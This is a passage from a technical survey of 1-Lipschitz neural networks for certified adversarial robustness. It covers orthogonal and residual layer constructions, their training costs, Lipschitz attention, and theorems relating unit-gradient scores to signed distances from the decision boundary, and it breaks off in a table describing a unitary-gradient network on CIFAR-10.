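A = [0, 0.5; −0.5, 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Then

I − A = [1, −0.5; 0.5, 1] and (I + A)⁻¹ = [0.8, −0.4; 0.4, 0.8],

and their product is

W = [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6].

The columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1, so W is orthogonal. It rotates the plane by about 53°. For example, it maps (2, 1) to (0.4, 2.2), and both vectors have length √5. The formula gives an orthogonal matrix for any skew-symmetric A because transposing W swaps I − A with I + A, which gives the inverse of W.

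The Cayley transform turns a 2 × 2 skew-symmetric matrix with entry a into a rotation by twice the arctangent of a, an angle that approaches 180° as a grows but never reaches it. In general, as Luo and colleagues note, the transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix that has −1 as an eigenvalue, such as a half-turn or a reflection.

The **matrix exponential** also turns a skew-symmetric matrix into an orthogonal one. For the same A, it gives a rotation by 0.5 radians, or about 29°. It can produce every rotation but no reflection. Computing it requires truncating an infinite series. Skew Orthogonal Convolution (SOC), the best-known layer of this kind, uses 5 terms in training and 12 at inference, according to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues). The truncated result is only approximately orthogonal, which can affect a certificate's validity.

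The **polar factor** is the orthogonal matrix closest to θ. To compute it, LOT (layer-wise orthogonal training) approximates the inverse square root of θᵀθ with ten steps of Newton's method. An alternative for fully connected layers requires less computation. It factors θᵀθ into triangular matrices, called a Cholesky decomposition, and uses them to make the columns of θ perpendicular one after another.

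**AOL**, short for almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layer, only bounds the gradient norm. It divides each column of θ by the square root of the sum of absolute values in the corresponding row of θᵀθ. To prove that this gives the bound, let S be the diagonal matrix of those row sums. Each diagonal entry of S − θᵀθ equals the sum of the absolute off-diagonal entries in its row, and a symmetric matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalues. So θᵀθ never exceeds S in any direction, and after rescaling it never exceeds the identity.

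For example, if θ has columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), then θᵀθ = [1, 1; 1, 2] and the row sums are 2 and 3. AOL divides the columns by √2 and √3, and the singular values become 1 and about 0.41. If the columns had been perpendicular, AOL would have divided each by its own length and produced an exactly orthogonal matrix. Hu and colleagues report that AOL layers, and the residual layers CPL and SLL, end up nearly orthogonal after training even though their construction doesn't require it.

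The **block reflector** flips the sign of every vector in the space spanned by the columns of θ and leaves all perpendicular vectors alone. With the single column (1, 2), the formula gives

W = [0.6, −0.8; −0.8, −0.6],

which contains the same numbers as the Cayley example but is a reflection. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, chose this formula because it is exact without iteration and only requires inverting a matrix as large as the number of columns in θ. The number of columns has to be smaller than the number of rows. A square invertible θ always gives W = −I, whatever its entries, and the layer could then learn nothing.

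A single block reflector is always symmetric, so it can't represent most orthogonal matrices. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this and argue from experiments that networks with many such layers are expressive enough. In those experiments, their accuracy was competitive with that of LOT and SOC.

### Why convolutions are harder

Most image networks use convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights (the kernel) at every position in the image. A 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights. Written as a matrix that acts on a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels, it has 65,536 rows and as many columns. Applying one of the formulas above to such a matrix would take far too much computation, and the result would generally no longer correspond to a small kernel.

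Making the kernel itself orthogonal does not help either. The kernel (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 as a vector, but when it slides over a row of pixels that all equal 1, every output is 1.4, because neighbouring positions overlap and their effects add up.

Hardly any single-channel convolution preserves lengths. Suppose the kernel (a, b, c) slides along a long row. A lone pixel of value 1 produces the pattern a, b, c, and a second such pixel two places further on produces the same pattern shifted by two. These two inputs are perpendicular, so a length-preserving layer must produce perpendicular outputs. The patterns overlap in only one position, where their product is ac, so a or c must be zero. The same argument with a shift of one shows that another weight must also be zero. The remaining weight is 1 or −1, so the convolution only shifts the row and perhaps changes its sign. Hu and colleagues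 state this as a theorem for images whose edges wrap around. The theorem requires a kernel that is small compared with the image. On a ring of three pixels, for example, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves lengths.

Useful orthogonal convolutions therefore have to mix channels. Li and colleagues' BCOP (block convolution orthogonal parameterisation) builds them from two kinds of piece. The first is a 1 × 1 convolution that multiplies the channels at each pixel by an orthogonal matrix. The second splits the channel values at each pixel into two perpendicular parts and shifts one of them by one pixel. Both preserve the norm of their input, so a chain of them does too. For a k × k kernel, BCOP combines one 1 × 1 convolution with k − 1 horizontal and k − 1 vertical shifts, which takes 2k − 1 matrices, or five for a 3 × 3 kernel. It orthogonalises these matrices by Björck iteration and multiplies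 the pieces out into one ordinary kernel.

SOC instead avoids the large matrix by making the kernel skew-symmetric, convolving the input with it repeatedly, and adding up the results with the weights of the exponential series. AOL needs only the row sums of absolute values, which it computes by convolving the kernel with itself.

Fourier-domain methods work because a convolution with wrapped edges acts on each spatial frequency separately. After a Fourier transform, the image has c values at each frequency, one per channel, and the convolution multiplies them by a c × c complex matrix. The convolution is orthogonal exactly when all of these matrices preserve length. The layer therefore uses the Cayley transform, the polar factor or the block reflector to make each matrix preserve length, multiplies the channel values by it, and transforms back.

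For example, with one channel and a ring of two pixels, the kernel (0.6, 0.8) multiplies the constant part of the signal by 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and the alternating part by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Dividing each factor by its absolute value gives 1 and −1. Transforming back gives the kernel (0, 1), which is a shift, consistent with the argument about single channels.

A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 frequencies, so the layer has to orthogonalise up to 1,024 matrices. The resulting kernel is usually as large as the image, so these layers multiply in the frequency domain, even at inference. Wrapping also makes the left edge of an image affect the right edge. To reduce this, Lai and colleagues pad the image with zeros before the transform and crop the border afterwards. Cropping cannot increase the output's norm, so the layer is still 1-Lipschitz, but they observed a small loss of norm.

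### Residual layers

Skip connections are difficult to use in these networks. Adding a skip connection around a 1-Lipschitz layer raises the Lipschitz bound to 2, and ten such layers in sequence have a bound of 1,024. Halving each sum restores the bound of 1 but can destroy the gradient. For example, if the layer computes −x, the average of x and −x is zero for every input, so the gradient is also zero.

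The convex potential layer (CPL) instead chooses the added term so that the sum is 1-Lipschitz without an extra factor:

h(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ σ(Wx + b),

where σ is ReLU or another non-decreasing 1-Lipschitz function. The reason lies in the Jacobian of h, which is

I − (2/‖W‖²) WᵀSW.

The diagonal matrix S contains the slopes of σ, all between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues of WᵀSW then lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the Jacobian lie between 1 − 2 = −1 and 1. Since the Jacobian is symmetric, its largest singular value is at most 1.

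With one input, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x), which is x for negative inputs and −x for positive ones, or −|x|. A residual ReLU layer can therefore produce the absolute value with slopes of ±1, which a plain stack of norm-constrained ReLU layers cannot. Brau and colleagues cite a more general theorem by Murari and co-workers, who proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded, closed set of inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for functions with several outputs.

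CPL does not preserve every gradient. If all units are active and W has a singular value equal to 1/√2 of its spectral norm, the layer's Jacobian has eigenvalue 1 − 2·½ = 0 in the corresponding direction, so a gradient in that direction vanishes.

The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) replaces the division by ‖W‖² with the AOL rescaling. In its simplest form it computes

h(x) = x − 2θD² σ(θᵀx + b),

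with the same matrix D as in AOL. Its Jacobian is I − 2(θD)S(θD)ᵀ. Since AOL guarantees that θD has a spectral norm of at most 1, the eigenvalues again lie between −1 and 1. SLL therefore needs no estimate of a spectral norm. The published version adds learnable positive weights to the row sums, which lets the layer divide its budget unevenly between units. A related design, the sandwich layer, places the activation between two matrices cut from a single orthogonal one.

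*Orthogonium* offers a simpler residual connection, which applies a layer to half of the channels and passes the other half on unchanged. The whole block preserves the gradient norm if the layer does.

### Updating orthogonal matrices directly

The third approach starts with orthogonal weight matrices and changes the optimiser so that they stay orthogonal. There is then no formula between the learned parameters and the weights, and no penalty. An ordinary gradient step would leave the set of orthogonal matrices, so LipNeXt uses a step that moves along it. For a weight matrix X, a loss f and a learning rate η, the update has two parts:

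G = ∇f(X) − X · sym(Xᵀ∇f(X)),

X_new = X · exp(−(η/2) · skew(XᵀG)).

Here sym(M) = (M + Mᵀ)/2 and skew(M) = (M − Mᵀ)/2. The first line removes the part of the gradient that points away from the set. The second line multiplies X by the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix. This exponential and X are both orthogonal, so their product is too.

Suppose X is the 2 × 2 identity, the gradient is [0, 1; 0, 0] and η = 0.1. An ordinary step gives [1, −0.1; 0, 1], whose spectral norm is 1.05. The LipNeXt update has G = [0, 0.5; −0.5, 0] and gives a rotation by 0.025 radians, whose spectral norm is exactly 1. The paper's pseudocode omits the skew step, so reimplementations should follow the formula.

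Computing a full matrix exponential at every step would be slow. Large networks train with small learning rates, so the matrix A inside the exponential is usually tiny. Hu and colleagues therefore approximate exp(A) by I + A + A²/2 when the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05. They add one or two more terms for larger A, and compute the full exponential only when the norm reaches 1.

For a 2 × 2 matrix below the 0.05 limit, the shortened series stretches vectors by less than one part in a million. These errors can add up over many thousands of steps, so once per epoch (one pass through the training data) the optimiser replaces each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Every few steps, it also returns to an earlier point and moves only half of the accumulated distance from there, which steadies the training.

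This kind of optimisation works for matrices but not directly for convolutions. Brau and colleagues know of no update that acts on a convolution kernel and keeps the convolution 1-Lipschitz. LipNeXt gets around the problem by having no learned kernels at all. Each block computes

σ(M Rᵀ S(R(x + p)) + b).

R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each pixel, p is a learned value for each pixel position, and σ is β-Abs. S shifts a different sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions and leaves the other three-quarters in place. Pixels that leave the image on one side re-enter on the other, so S only rearranges numbers and preserves length exactly.

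A single block can combine information only from adjacent pixels, but a stack of blocks covers larger areas, as a stack of 3 × 3 convolutions does. Removing the shifts reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting all channels also reduced it, to 79.0%. Hu and colleagues suspect that the network then loses information about where things are in the image.

LipNeXt's design resembles one step of BCOP, which also moves part of the channel values by one pixel. BCOP multiplies its steps together into one kernel, while LipNeXt keeps them separate and places an activation after each block.

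### Cost in training and at inference

In the table below, c is the number of channels, k the kernel width and s the image width in pixels. The entries for AOL, BCOP, Cayley, LOT, SOC, CPL and SLL follow the analysis by Prach and colleagues.

| Method | Added work in training | Work at inference |
|---|---|---|
| Parseval penalty | A few matrix products per update | Same as an ordinary network |
| AOL | Convolving the kernel with itself; grows with c³k⁴ | One ordinary convolution |
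| BCOP | Björck iteration on 2k − 1 matrices and assembly of the kernel; grows with c³ | One ordinary convolution |
| Cayley, LOT | Orthogonalising a matrix at each frequency; grows with s²c³, times the number of Newton steps for LOT | Fourier transform, multiplication, inverse transform |
| BRO | The same, but with smaller inverses and no iteration | Fourier transform, multiplication, inverse transform |
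| SOC | About five convolutions instead of one | About twelve convolutions, or one with a larger stored kernel |
| CPL | Power method and a second convolution | Two convolutions |
| SLL | AOL rescaling and a second convolution | Two convolutions |
| LipNeXt | At most five extra matrix products per update | Matrix products and shifts |

The computation in an ordinary convolution grows with the batch size and with c², where c is the number of channels. The computation needed to constrain the weights doesn't depend on the batch size, but for most methods it grows with c³, so it takes up a larger share of the total in wide networks. The weights are fixed after training, so a system can compute them once and store them, which removes most of the extra computation at inference.

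Memory is often the tighter limit. Prach and colleagues estimate that the Cayley layer must store about 1.5·s²c² numbers for its weight computation during training. For 32 × 32 images, this is about 170 times the size of an ordinary 3 × 3 kernel. LOT needs even more memory because it stores the results of each Newton step.

Lai and colleagues met this limit when they compared layers within one architecture. They could fit twelve BRO layers, but only six Cayley layers and two LOT layers. The networks therefore differ in depth as well as layer type, which confounds comparisons of their accuracy.

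*Orthogonium* collects many of these layers in one PyTorch library. Its default convolution extends BCOP to kernels that skip pixels, process channels in separate groups or enlarge the image, all of which modern image networks use. Because the result is an ordinary kernel, training on ImageNet with a batch size of 256 took at most 13% longer than with unconstrained convolutions.

The library also computes SOC differently. Brau and colleagues say that SOC's weights cannot be stored, because the original code recomputes the series for each input. Boissin and colleagues instead apply the series to the kernel and store the result. One convolution then replaces several, but its kernel is larger, so the savings are mainly in memory. The library's tests compare each layer's singular values with 1 and have revealed errors in published code.

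LipNeXt was the fastest network for its size in measurements published by Hu and colleagues. On a machine with eight H100 processors, a version with one billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per epoch on ImageNet, while a network of BRO layers with 86 million parameters took 10.5 minutes. One reason is that LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, which current processors are built for, while Fourier-domain layers need complex numbers at higher precision.

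### Attention

None of these constructions covers attention, the operation at the centre of transformer networks. Attention takes a sequence of n vectors, called tokens, and replaces each one with a weighted average of all of them. With the tokens as the rows of x, it computes

softmax(x W_Q W_Kᵀ xᵀ / √d) x W_V,

where W_Q, W_K and W_V are learned matrices, d is the token length, and softmax turns each row of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. The input appears both in the weights and in the values that they average, and because of this the output can change at an unlimited rate.

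Let the tokens be the numbers 0, t and −t, and let all learned matrices equal 1. The first token's attention weights are all equal, so its output is 0. If the first token changes from 0 to a small ε, its weight on t rises by about εt/3 and its weight on −t falls by the same amount. Including the change in the token's own value, the output changes by about ε(2t² + 1)/3. The rate of change is 67 for t = 10 and about 6,667 for t = 100. Because t can be arbitrarily large, dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Limiting the size of the tokens would make the constant finite, but it would still grow with the square of the limit.

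The attention formula has to change, because all the weight matrices in this example are already orthogonal. One replacement scores pairs of tokens by their negative squared distance instead of their dot product. It is Lipschitz, but its bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. Another, LipsFormer, uses a scaled cosine similarity. It also replaces layer normalisation, which amplifies differences without limit when the entries of a token are almost equal. Brau and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and that Lipschitz attention had so far been more useful for stabilising training than for certification.

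## Theorems on when a score equals the distance to the decision boundary

Layers that preserve gradients make a tight certificate possible but don't guarantee one, because the score gap must also keep shrinking at its maximum rate all the way to the decision boundary. For two classes and a single score, a signed distance function always meets this condition. It gives each input its distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The linear score w·x + b is a signed distance function when w has length 1.

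*Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) proposed classifiers whose scores are signed distances to the decision boundary. The output of such a classifier would give the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, which is NP-hard to compute for ReLU networks in general. Designers cannot control these distances directly, so the theorems relate them to the length of the gradient, which designers can control through the layers.

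### The gradient of a distance

Let d be a signed distance function, x an input on the positive side and p the boundary point nearest to x. Move x straight towards p by a small amount t. The distance to p drops by t, and no other boundary point can now be closer than p, because it would already have been closer to x at the start. In this direction, d therefore falls at a rate of exactly 1. It can't change faster than that in any direction, since moving a point by t changes its distance to every boundary point by at most t. A gradient with these two properties must be the unit vector that points from p to x:

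∇d(x) = (x − p)/‖x − p‖.

The nearest boundary point is then one step away:

x* = x − d(x)∇d(x).

The formula also holds on the negative side, where d is negative and the gradient points toward the boundary instead of away from it. One forward and one backward pass through a network with such a score would give the smallest adversarial perturbation itself, −d(x)∇d(x).

All of this assumes that the gradient exists. If x has two nearest boundary points, d falls at rate 1 towards both, and no single vector points directly away from both, so d has no gradient at x. Herbert Federer proved in 1959 that a unique nearest point is enough for the gradient to exist, and Brau and colleagues rely on his theorem.

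Their example of a curved boundary is f(x) = ‖x‖ − 1, which is zero on the unit circle, or on the unit sphere when there are more inputs. At x = (3, 4), the score is 5 − 1 = 4 and the gradient is x/‖x‖ = (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the score times the gradient from x gives (3, 4) − 4·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8), which lies on the circle. At (0.3, 0.4), inside the circle, the score is −0.5 and the same step leads to the same boundary point.

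At the origin, the score is −1, which is still the correct signed distance. But every point of the circle is equally near, and the score has no gradient there because it rises at rate 1 in all directions. As the input moves from left to right through the origin along the horizontal axis, the nearest boundary point jumps from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). For any 1-Lipschitz function, the points without a gradient form a set of zero volume.

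### From unit gradient back to distance

Brau and colleagues proved a converse theorem. Let U be an open set that contains the whole decision boundary, the set where f(x) = 0. If f is smooth on U and its gradient has length 1 at every point of U, then f equals the signed distance function on some open set around the boundary.

The proof uses paths that start on the decision boundary, where f = 0, and follow ∇f at unit speed. Since ∇f has length 1, f rises along such a path at the rate ∇f · ∇f = 1, so after a distance s the score is exactly s. Along any other curve from the boundary to the same end point, f changes by at most 1 per unit of length, so the curve must have length at least s. The gradient path is therefore the shortest route, which makes it a straight line, and s is the distance from the end point to the boundary.

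Brau and colleagues use the implicit function theorem for the remaining step, which is to show that these paths reach every point near the boundary. Because f changes at a nonzero rate along the paths, the path through any point close enough to the boundary leads, forwards or backwards, to a point where the score is zero.

The theorem covers only a neighbourhood of the boundary because the comparison between curves holds only inside U. Outside U the slope may exceed 1, and a path through that region could be shorter than s. For points very close to the boundary, any path shorter than s would be too short to leave U.

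The smoothness requirement can be relaxed. *Boundary regularity for the distance functions, and the eikonal equation* (2024) restates a theorem by Caffarelli and Crandall on the eikonal equation, ‖∇f‖ = 1. If f has a gradient of length 1 at every point of an open set, then f is locally a distance function up to an added constant.

### Why the gradient must fail somewhere

Ideally, the score would be smooth and have a unit gradient at every input, but only linear classifiers achieve this. Sakai (1996), in *On Riemannian Manifolds Admitting a Function Whose Gradient Is of Constant Norm*, recalls the known result that a smooth function on all of n-dimensional space has a gradient of constant length only if it is affine, of the form w·x + b. His own theorem extends this result to a class of curved spaces, and the argument needs only two continuous derivatives.

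This again follows from the gradient paths, which are straight lines perpendicular to the level sets of f (the sets on which f is constant). If the gradient exists everywhere, these lines continue forever in both directions and never meet, since the gradient at a meeting point would have to point in two directions. Sakai calculates that if a level set has curvature λ at some point, the gap between neighbouring paths there is proportional to 1 + λt at distance t along them. If λ were nonzero, the gap would close at t = −1/λ and the paths would meet. So every level set is flat, and f must be affine.

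For ‖x‖ − 1, the boundary has curvature 1 and the paths meet at t = −1, which is the origin, where the gradient does not exist.

A classifier with a curved boundary must therefore lack a smooth unit gradient somewhere, so Brau and colleagues require the gradient to have unit length only almost everywhere. This condition suits networks with absolute-value or MaxMin activations, which consist of linear pieces joined at kinks. The kinks have zero volume, so a randomly chosen input almost never lies on one, but they still matter a great deal for the distance.

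### What "almost everywhere" gives up

Take a single input x and the score f(x) = min(x, 1 + |x − 3|):

| Range | f(x) | Slope | How far the score falls short of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x below 2 | x | 1 | 0 |
| x between 2 and 3 | 4 − x | −1 | 2x − 4 |
| x above 3 | x − 2 | 1 | 2 |

The slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the kinks 2 and 3, and the only zero is at x = 0. The theorem holds here because the score is exact around 0, but the score is no longer exact past the first kink. For example, f(3) = 1, while the distance from 3 to the boundary is 3. Past the first kink, the step formula can also move a point away from the boundary. At x = 2.5 the score is 1.5 and the slope is −1, so the step leads to 2.5 + 1.5 = 4.

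The certificate is still valid. The score is continuous and its slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so it is 1-Lipschitz and can't be larger than the distance to the decision boundary. At x = 3, the certified radius of 1 is correct but only a third of that distance.

Evaluating the score at x* takes one more forward pass and shows whether a radius is exact. If the result is zero, x* is a boundary point at distance |f(x)|, and the certificate rules out any closer one. For x = 1.5, for example, x* is 0 and the radius of 1.5 is exact. If the result isn't zero, as with f(4) = 2 in the example above, the radius is too small, because with an exact score x* would be the nearest boundary point.

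Kinks are a bigger problem when they touch the boundary, because the score can then understate the distance by the same factor however close the input is to the boundary. Let f(x) = max(x₁, x₂), which is the larger output of a MaxMin unit. Its gradient is (1, 0) or (0, 1) away from the diagonal, so its length there is 1. The boundary consists of two half-lines that meet at a right angle at the origin. At (3, 4) the score is 4, but the nearest boundary point is the origin, at distance 5. The ratio is the same at (0.003, 0.004), where the score is 0.004 and the distance is 0.005. On the diagonal, where both coordinates are positive, the distance is √2 times the score. With the maximum of 100 coordinates, the distance can be ten times the score.

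The theorem doesn't apply here because f isn't smooth at the corner. No choice of weights would make f equal the distance everywhere. On the outer side of a corner, the nearest boundary point is the corner itself, so the points at a given distance form an arc, which a piecewise linear function can only approximate. Networks of this kind typically have boundaries made of flat pieces joined at corners, so their scores can approximate a signed distance function but not equal it everywhere. Attacks are needed to measure how close the scores are to the true distance.

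The theorem would still fail if kinks were forbidden altogether. Deville and Jaramillo (2008), in *Almost classical solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi equations*, proved that in two or more dimensions, even on curved spaces such as the surface of a sphere, there is a function that has a gradient at every point, with length 1 almost everywhere. On a sphere, such a function must have a maximum, where its gradient is zero.

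Scores that underestimate the distance are useful in computer graphics. To find where a ray of light hits an object, a renderer can repeatedly move along the ray by the value of a distance function. Coiffier and Béthune (2024) point out in *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* that an underestimate only adds steps, while an overestimate can carry the ray through the surface. In the example with one input, a walk from 3 towards 0 first moves by f(3) = 1 to reach 2, then by f(2) = 2 to reach 0, which recovers the full distance of 3. With thousands of inputs, such a walk would check only one direction.

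Coiffier and Béthune also compare two ways of getting a gradient close to length 1. Penalising other lengths during training stabilises the gradient but, like the Parseval penalty, doesn't guarantee a slope of at most 1. So they build the network from SLL layers, which do guarantee it, and use the training loss to push the slope up towards 1.

### Several classes

With more than two classes, Brau and colleagues define a signed distance classifier as one in which every difference f_i − f_j equals the signed distance to the set where classes i and j tie. Suppose l is the predicted class and s the runner-up. The distance to the tie with any rival j is f_l − f_j, which is smallest for the class with the second-highest score. The margin is therefore the exact distance to the decision boundary, and the nearest boundary point is

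x* = x − (f_l(x) − f_s(x)) ∇(f_l − f_s)(x).

The corresponding gradient condition is that ∇(f_i − f_j) has length 1 for every pair of classes. For three classes this fixes the angles between the gradients. Write n₁₂ for the gradient of f₁ − f₂, and likewise for the other pairs. Adding f₁ − f₂ and f₂ − f₃ gives f₁ − f₃, so n₁₃ = n₁₂ + n₂₃. Taking squared lengths,

1 = ‖n₁₃‖² = 1 + 1 + 2 n₁₂ · n₂₃, and therefore n₁₂ · n₂₃ = −1/2.

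The two gradients are 120° apart. Equivalently, the gradients of the three scores are the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. One such triangle has corners (0.577, 0), (−0.289, 0.5) and (−0.289, −0.5). If each score is the dot product of x with one corner, the input (2, 1) has scores 1.155, −0.077 and −1.077. The margin is 1.232, and x* is (0.933, 1.616), where the first two scores are both 0.539.

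In this classifier, each class occupies a 120° sector of the plane. Wherever three classes meet in the plane and the scores are smooth, the angles must also be 120°. If one class fills the lower half of the plane and two others split the upper half equally, the angles at the junction are 180°, 90° and 90°, so no smooth signed distance classifier has these regions. Four classes need four gradients at equal distances from one another, which is possible in three dimensions but not in two. In general, C classes need at least C − 1 input dimensions.

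With three classes in the plane, the boundaries must also be straight. A field of unit vectors can be the gradient of a function only if its direction stays constant along the field. Since n₁₂ and n₂₃ always differ by 120°, they turn together. Their directions must then stay constant along both n₁₂ and n₂₃, and therefore everywhere. So the unit circle, which can be the boundary when there are only two classes, can't separate two of three classes in the plane.

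Three inputs already leave room for curves. Let f₁ − f₂ = x₃ and

f₂ − f₃ = −x₃/2 + (√3/2)(√(x₁² + x₂²) − 1).

All three differences have unit gradients away from the x₃ axis, and classes 2 and 3 tie on a cone. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs and ten classes, so there are more than enough dimensions for a similar construction.

### Whether exactness costs accuracy

Almost any two-class classifier can have a signed distance as its score. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) define the signed distance function of any two-class classifier, even one without continuous scores. They note that this function is 1-Lipschitz and that, under mild conditions, its sign recovers the original predictions.

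An exact margin is also possible for any number of classes, because the angle condition is stronger than necessary for a certificate. One construction sets each class's score to half the signed distance to the edge of its own region, positive inside. For an input at distance d from the edge of its region, the predicted class has score d/2. The nearest rival region is also at distance d, so the best rival score is −d/2, and the margin is exactly d. This works for any arrangement of regions, including the junction with two right angles. Each score has a slope of at most 1/2, so the difference between any two scores has a slope of at most 1.

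The geometry therefore allows an exact certificate at any clean accuracy. Accuracy is lost in practice because a network can represent only some of these functions, and training has to find a good one. Brau and colleagues impose the stricter condition on all pairs because they can guarantee it layer by layer, without knowing the regions in advance.

### Learning a signed distance from examples

Signed distances were first used in classification to improve accuracy. Support vector machines, then a leading method, fitted a function to the labels +1 and −1. In *The Signed Distance Function*, Boczko and Young (2005) proposed fitting one to signed distances instead, which carry more information about the shape of the regions.

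The training data contain labels but no distances to the boundary, so the method estimates them. It starts with the distance from each training point to the nearest point of the other class, which is too large because the boundary lies between the two. It then subtracts half of that other point's first estimate. If two points are 4 apart and each is the other's nearest point of the opposite class, both first estimates are 4 and both corrected estimates are 4 − 2 = 2, which places the boundary halfway between them. A standard regression then extends these values to all inputs.

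In 550 tests on classes separable by a straight line, Boczko and Young's method classified about 98% of points correctly, compared with 96% for the best support vector machine from a standard package. On a 4 × 4 checkerboard, the accuracies were 96.3% and 94.5%, although another support vector method had reached 97.1%. On a prostate tumour dataset, they were 94.1% and 92.2%, a difference of two patients out of 102. Boczko and Young called the results promising but not conclusive. Their regression didn't limit the slope of the fitted function, so its values were estimates of the distance to the decision boundary, not certified lower bounds.

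Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, added the missing constraint. They studied one-class classification, in which the training data contain only normal examples and the task is to recognise anomalies. Their network learns the signed distance to the edge of the region that the normal data occupy. For a label y of 1 (normal) or −1 (artificial negative example), the loss is

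λ max(0, m − y f(x)) − y f(x).

The first term penalises scores on the wrong side of zero or within m of it. The last term rewards pushing the scores of the two groups further apart, and only the 1-Lipschitz constraint limits this. The best score therefore rises as steeply as the constraint allows, with a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. Béthune and colleagues state that if the negative examples fill the surrounding space up to a narrow gap, the function with the lowest loss is the signed distance shifted by m.

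Random negative examples rarely land near the data when there are many inputs, so the method moves them there. It starts from a random point z and takes small steps along

−(f(z) + ε) ∇f(z) / ‖∇f(z)‖²,

stopping at a random fraction of the way. This is the step to x* again, aimed at the score −ε just outside the boundary and corrected for gradients shorter than 1. The network and the negative examples improve in turn.

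The results, from 2023, depended heavily on the data. Béthune and colleagues measured the probability that a normal example scores higher than an anomalous one, for which guessing gives 50%. They also computed a certified version, which allows an attacker to move every example by up to ε and so to close a gap of 2ε:

| Data | No attack | Certified at 16/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Deep SVDD, no attack |
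|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95.5% | 89.9% | 78.4% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 48.8% | 38.4% | 64.8% |

Deep SVDD, an unconstrained neural network for the same task, provides no certificate. The signed distance is no less accurate than Deep SVDD on MNIST, but it is clearly less accurate on CIFAR-10, where its certified figures fall below chance. A network trained on cats and tested against dogs barely exceeded 55%.

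Béthune and colleagues attribute these failures to the Euclidean distance, which is a poor measure of how similar two photographs are. Their method depends on that distance for its accuracy as well as its certificate, because it must infer the edge of the normal region from geometry alone. When every class has labelled examples, training can place the boundary where it best separates the classes, and the score only has to measure the distance to that boundary.

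## The unitary-gradient network and its accuracy on CIFAR-10

Brau and colleagues built a network to approximate a signed distance classifier. All of its score differences have unit gradients almost everywhere, so its margin is a certified radius without being divided by anything. The design puts one condition on the inner layers and another on the last layer. The first seems to lower the network's accuracy on small images.

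### Two conditions on the layers

Take a network with L inner layers and a last linear layer that has one row of weights W_i per class. Let J₁, …, J_L be the Jacobians of the inner layers at some input. By the chain rule, the gradient of a score difference, written as a row, is

∇(f_h − f_k) = (W_h − W_k) J_L ⋯ J₂ J₁.

Its squared length is this row multiplied by its own transpose:

(W_h − W_k) J_L ⋯ J₂ J₁ J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ ⋯ J_Lᵀ (W_h − W_k)ᵀ.

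If J₁J₁ᵀ = I, the two middle factors cancel, leaving J₂J₂ᵀ in the middle. If every inner layer satisfies JJᵀ = I, all the inner factors cancel this way and only ‖W_h − W_k‖² remains. The gradient then has length 1 exactly when rows h and k of the last layer are distance 1 apart. Brau and colleagues call the last layer a unitary pair difference layer when every pair of its rows is distance 1 apart. In their numerical check on a five-class network with 512 random inputs, all the gradients had length 1 up to rounding.

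The network uses Björck iteration for its fully connected layers and the Cayley transform for its convolutions. It can also use max-pooling over windows that don't overlap, because each output copies a different input. An activation function that acts on each number separately has a diagonal Jacobian J whose diagonal entries are the function's slopes, so JJᵀ = I requires every slope to be 1 or −1. The absolute value is the simplest such function that isn't linear. Brau and colleagues also tested MaxMin and an older function, OPLU. By their definitions, both sort pairs of values, so they can differ only in how they pair and order the channels.

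Batch normalisation does not satisfy the condition, so the design omits it. The design also omits residual layers, because Brau and colleagues found it unclear whether a layer of the form x + g(x) could satisfy JJᵀ = I. The layer x − 2θ·ReLU(θᵀx + b) does satisfy it if the columns of θ are perpendicular and have length 1. Its Jacobian is I − 2θSθᵀ, where S is diagonal with entries 0 or 1. This matrix flips the sign of the columns of θ for which S has a 1 and leaves all directions perpendicular to them unchanged, so it is orthogonal. A unitary-gradient network with skip connections therefore seems possible, using this special case of the SLL layer.

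### Adding channels without adding numbers

The condition JJᵀ = I rules out widening layers because the rows of J must be perpendicular, and an N-dimensional space can contain at most N perpendicular rows. A convolution that keeps the image size therefore can't increase the number of channels. A colour image has only three channels, whereas ordinary image networks create dozens in their first layer, and other 1-Lipschitz networks can too.

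The network avoids this problem with PixelUnshuffle, a layer that shrinks the image and adds channels. It divides each channel into 2 × 2 squares and sends the four pixels of each square to four different channels. For example, a single-channel image with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) becomes four one-pixel channels with values 1, 2, 3 and 4. The layer only rearranges numbers, so its Jacobian J has a single 1 in every row and column and 0s elsewhere, which gives JJᵀ = I.

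Each of the network's five blocks applies two 3 × 3 convolutions, with an activation after each, and then a PixelUnshuffle. A CIFAR-10 image passes through them as follows, where the weight counts follow from the layer sizes in the published code:

| Block | Channels × height × width in the convolutions | Convolution weights | After PixelUnshuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 32 × 32 | 162 | 12 × 16 × 16 |
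| 2 | 12 × 16 × 16 | 2,592 | 48 × 8 × 8 |
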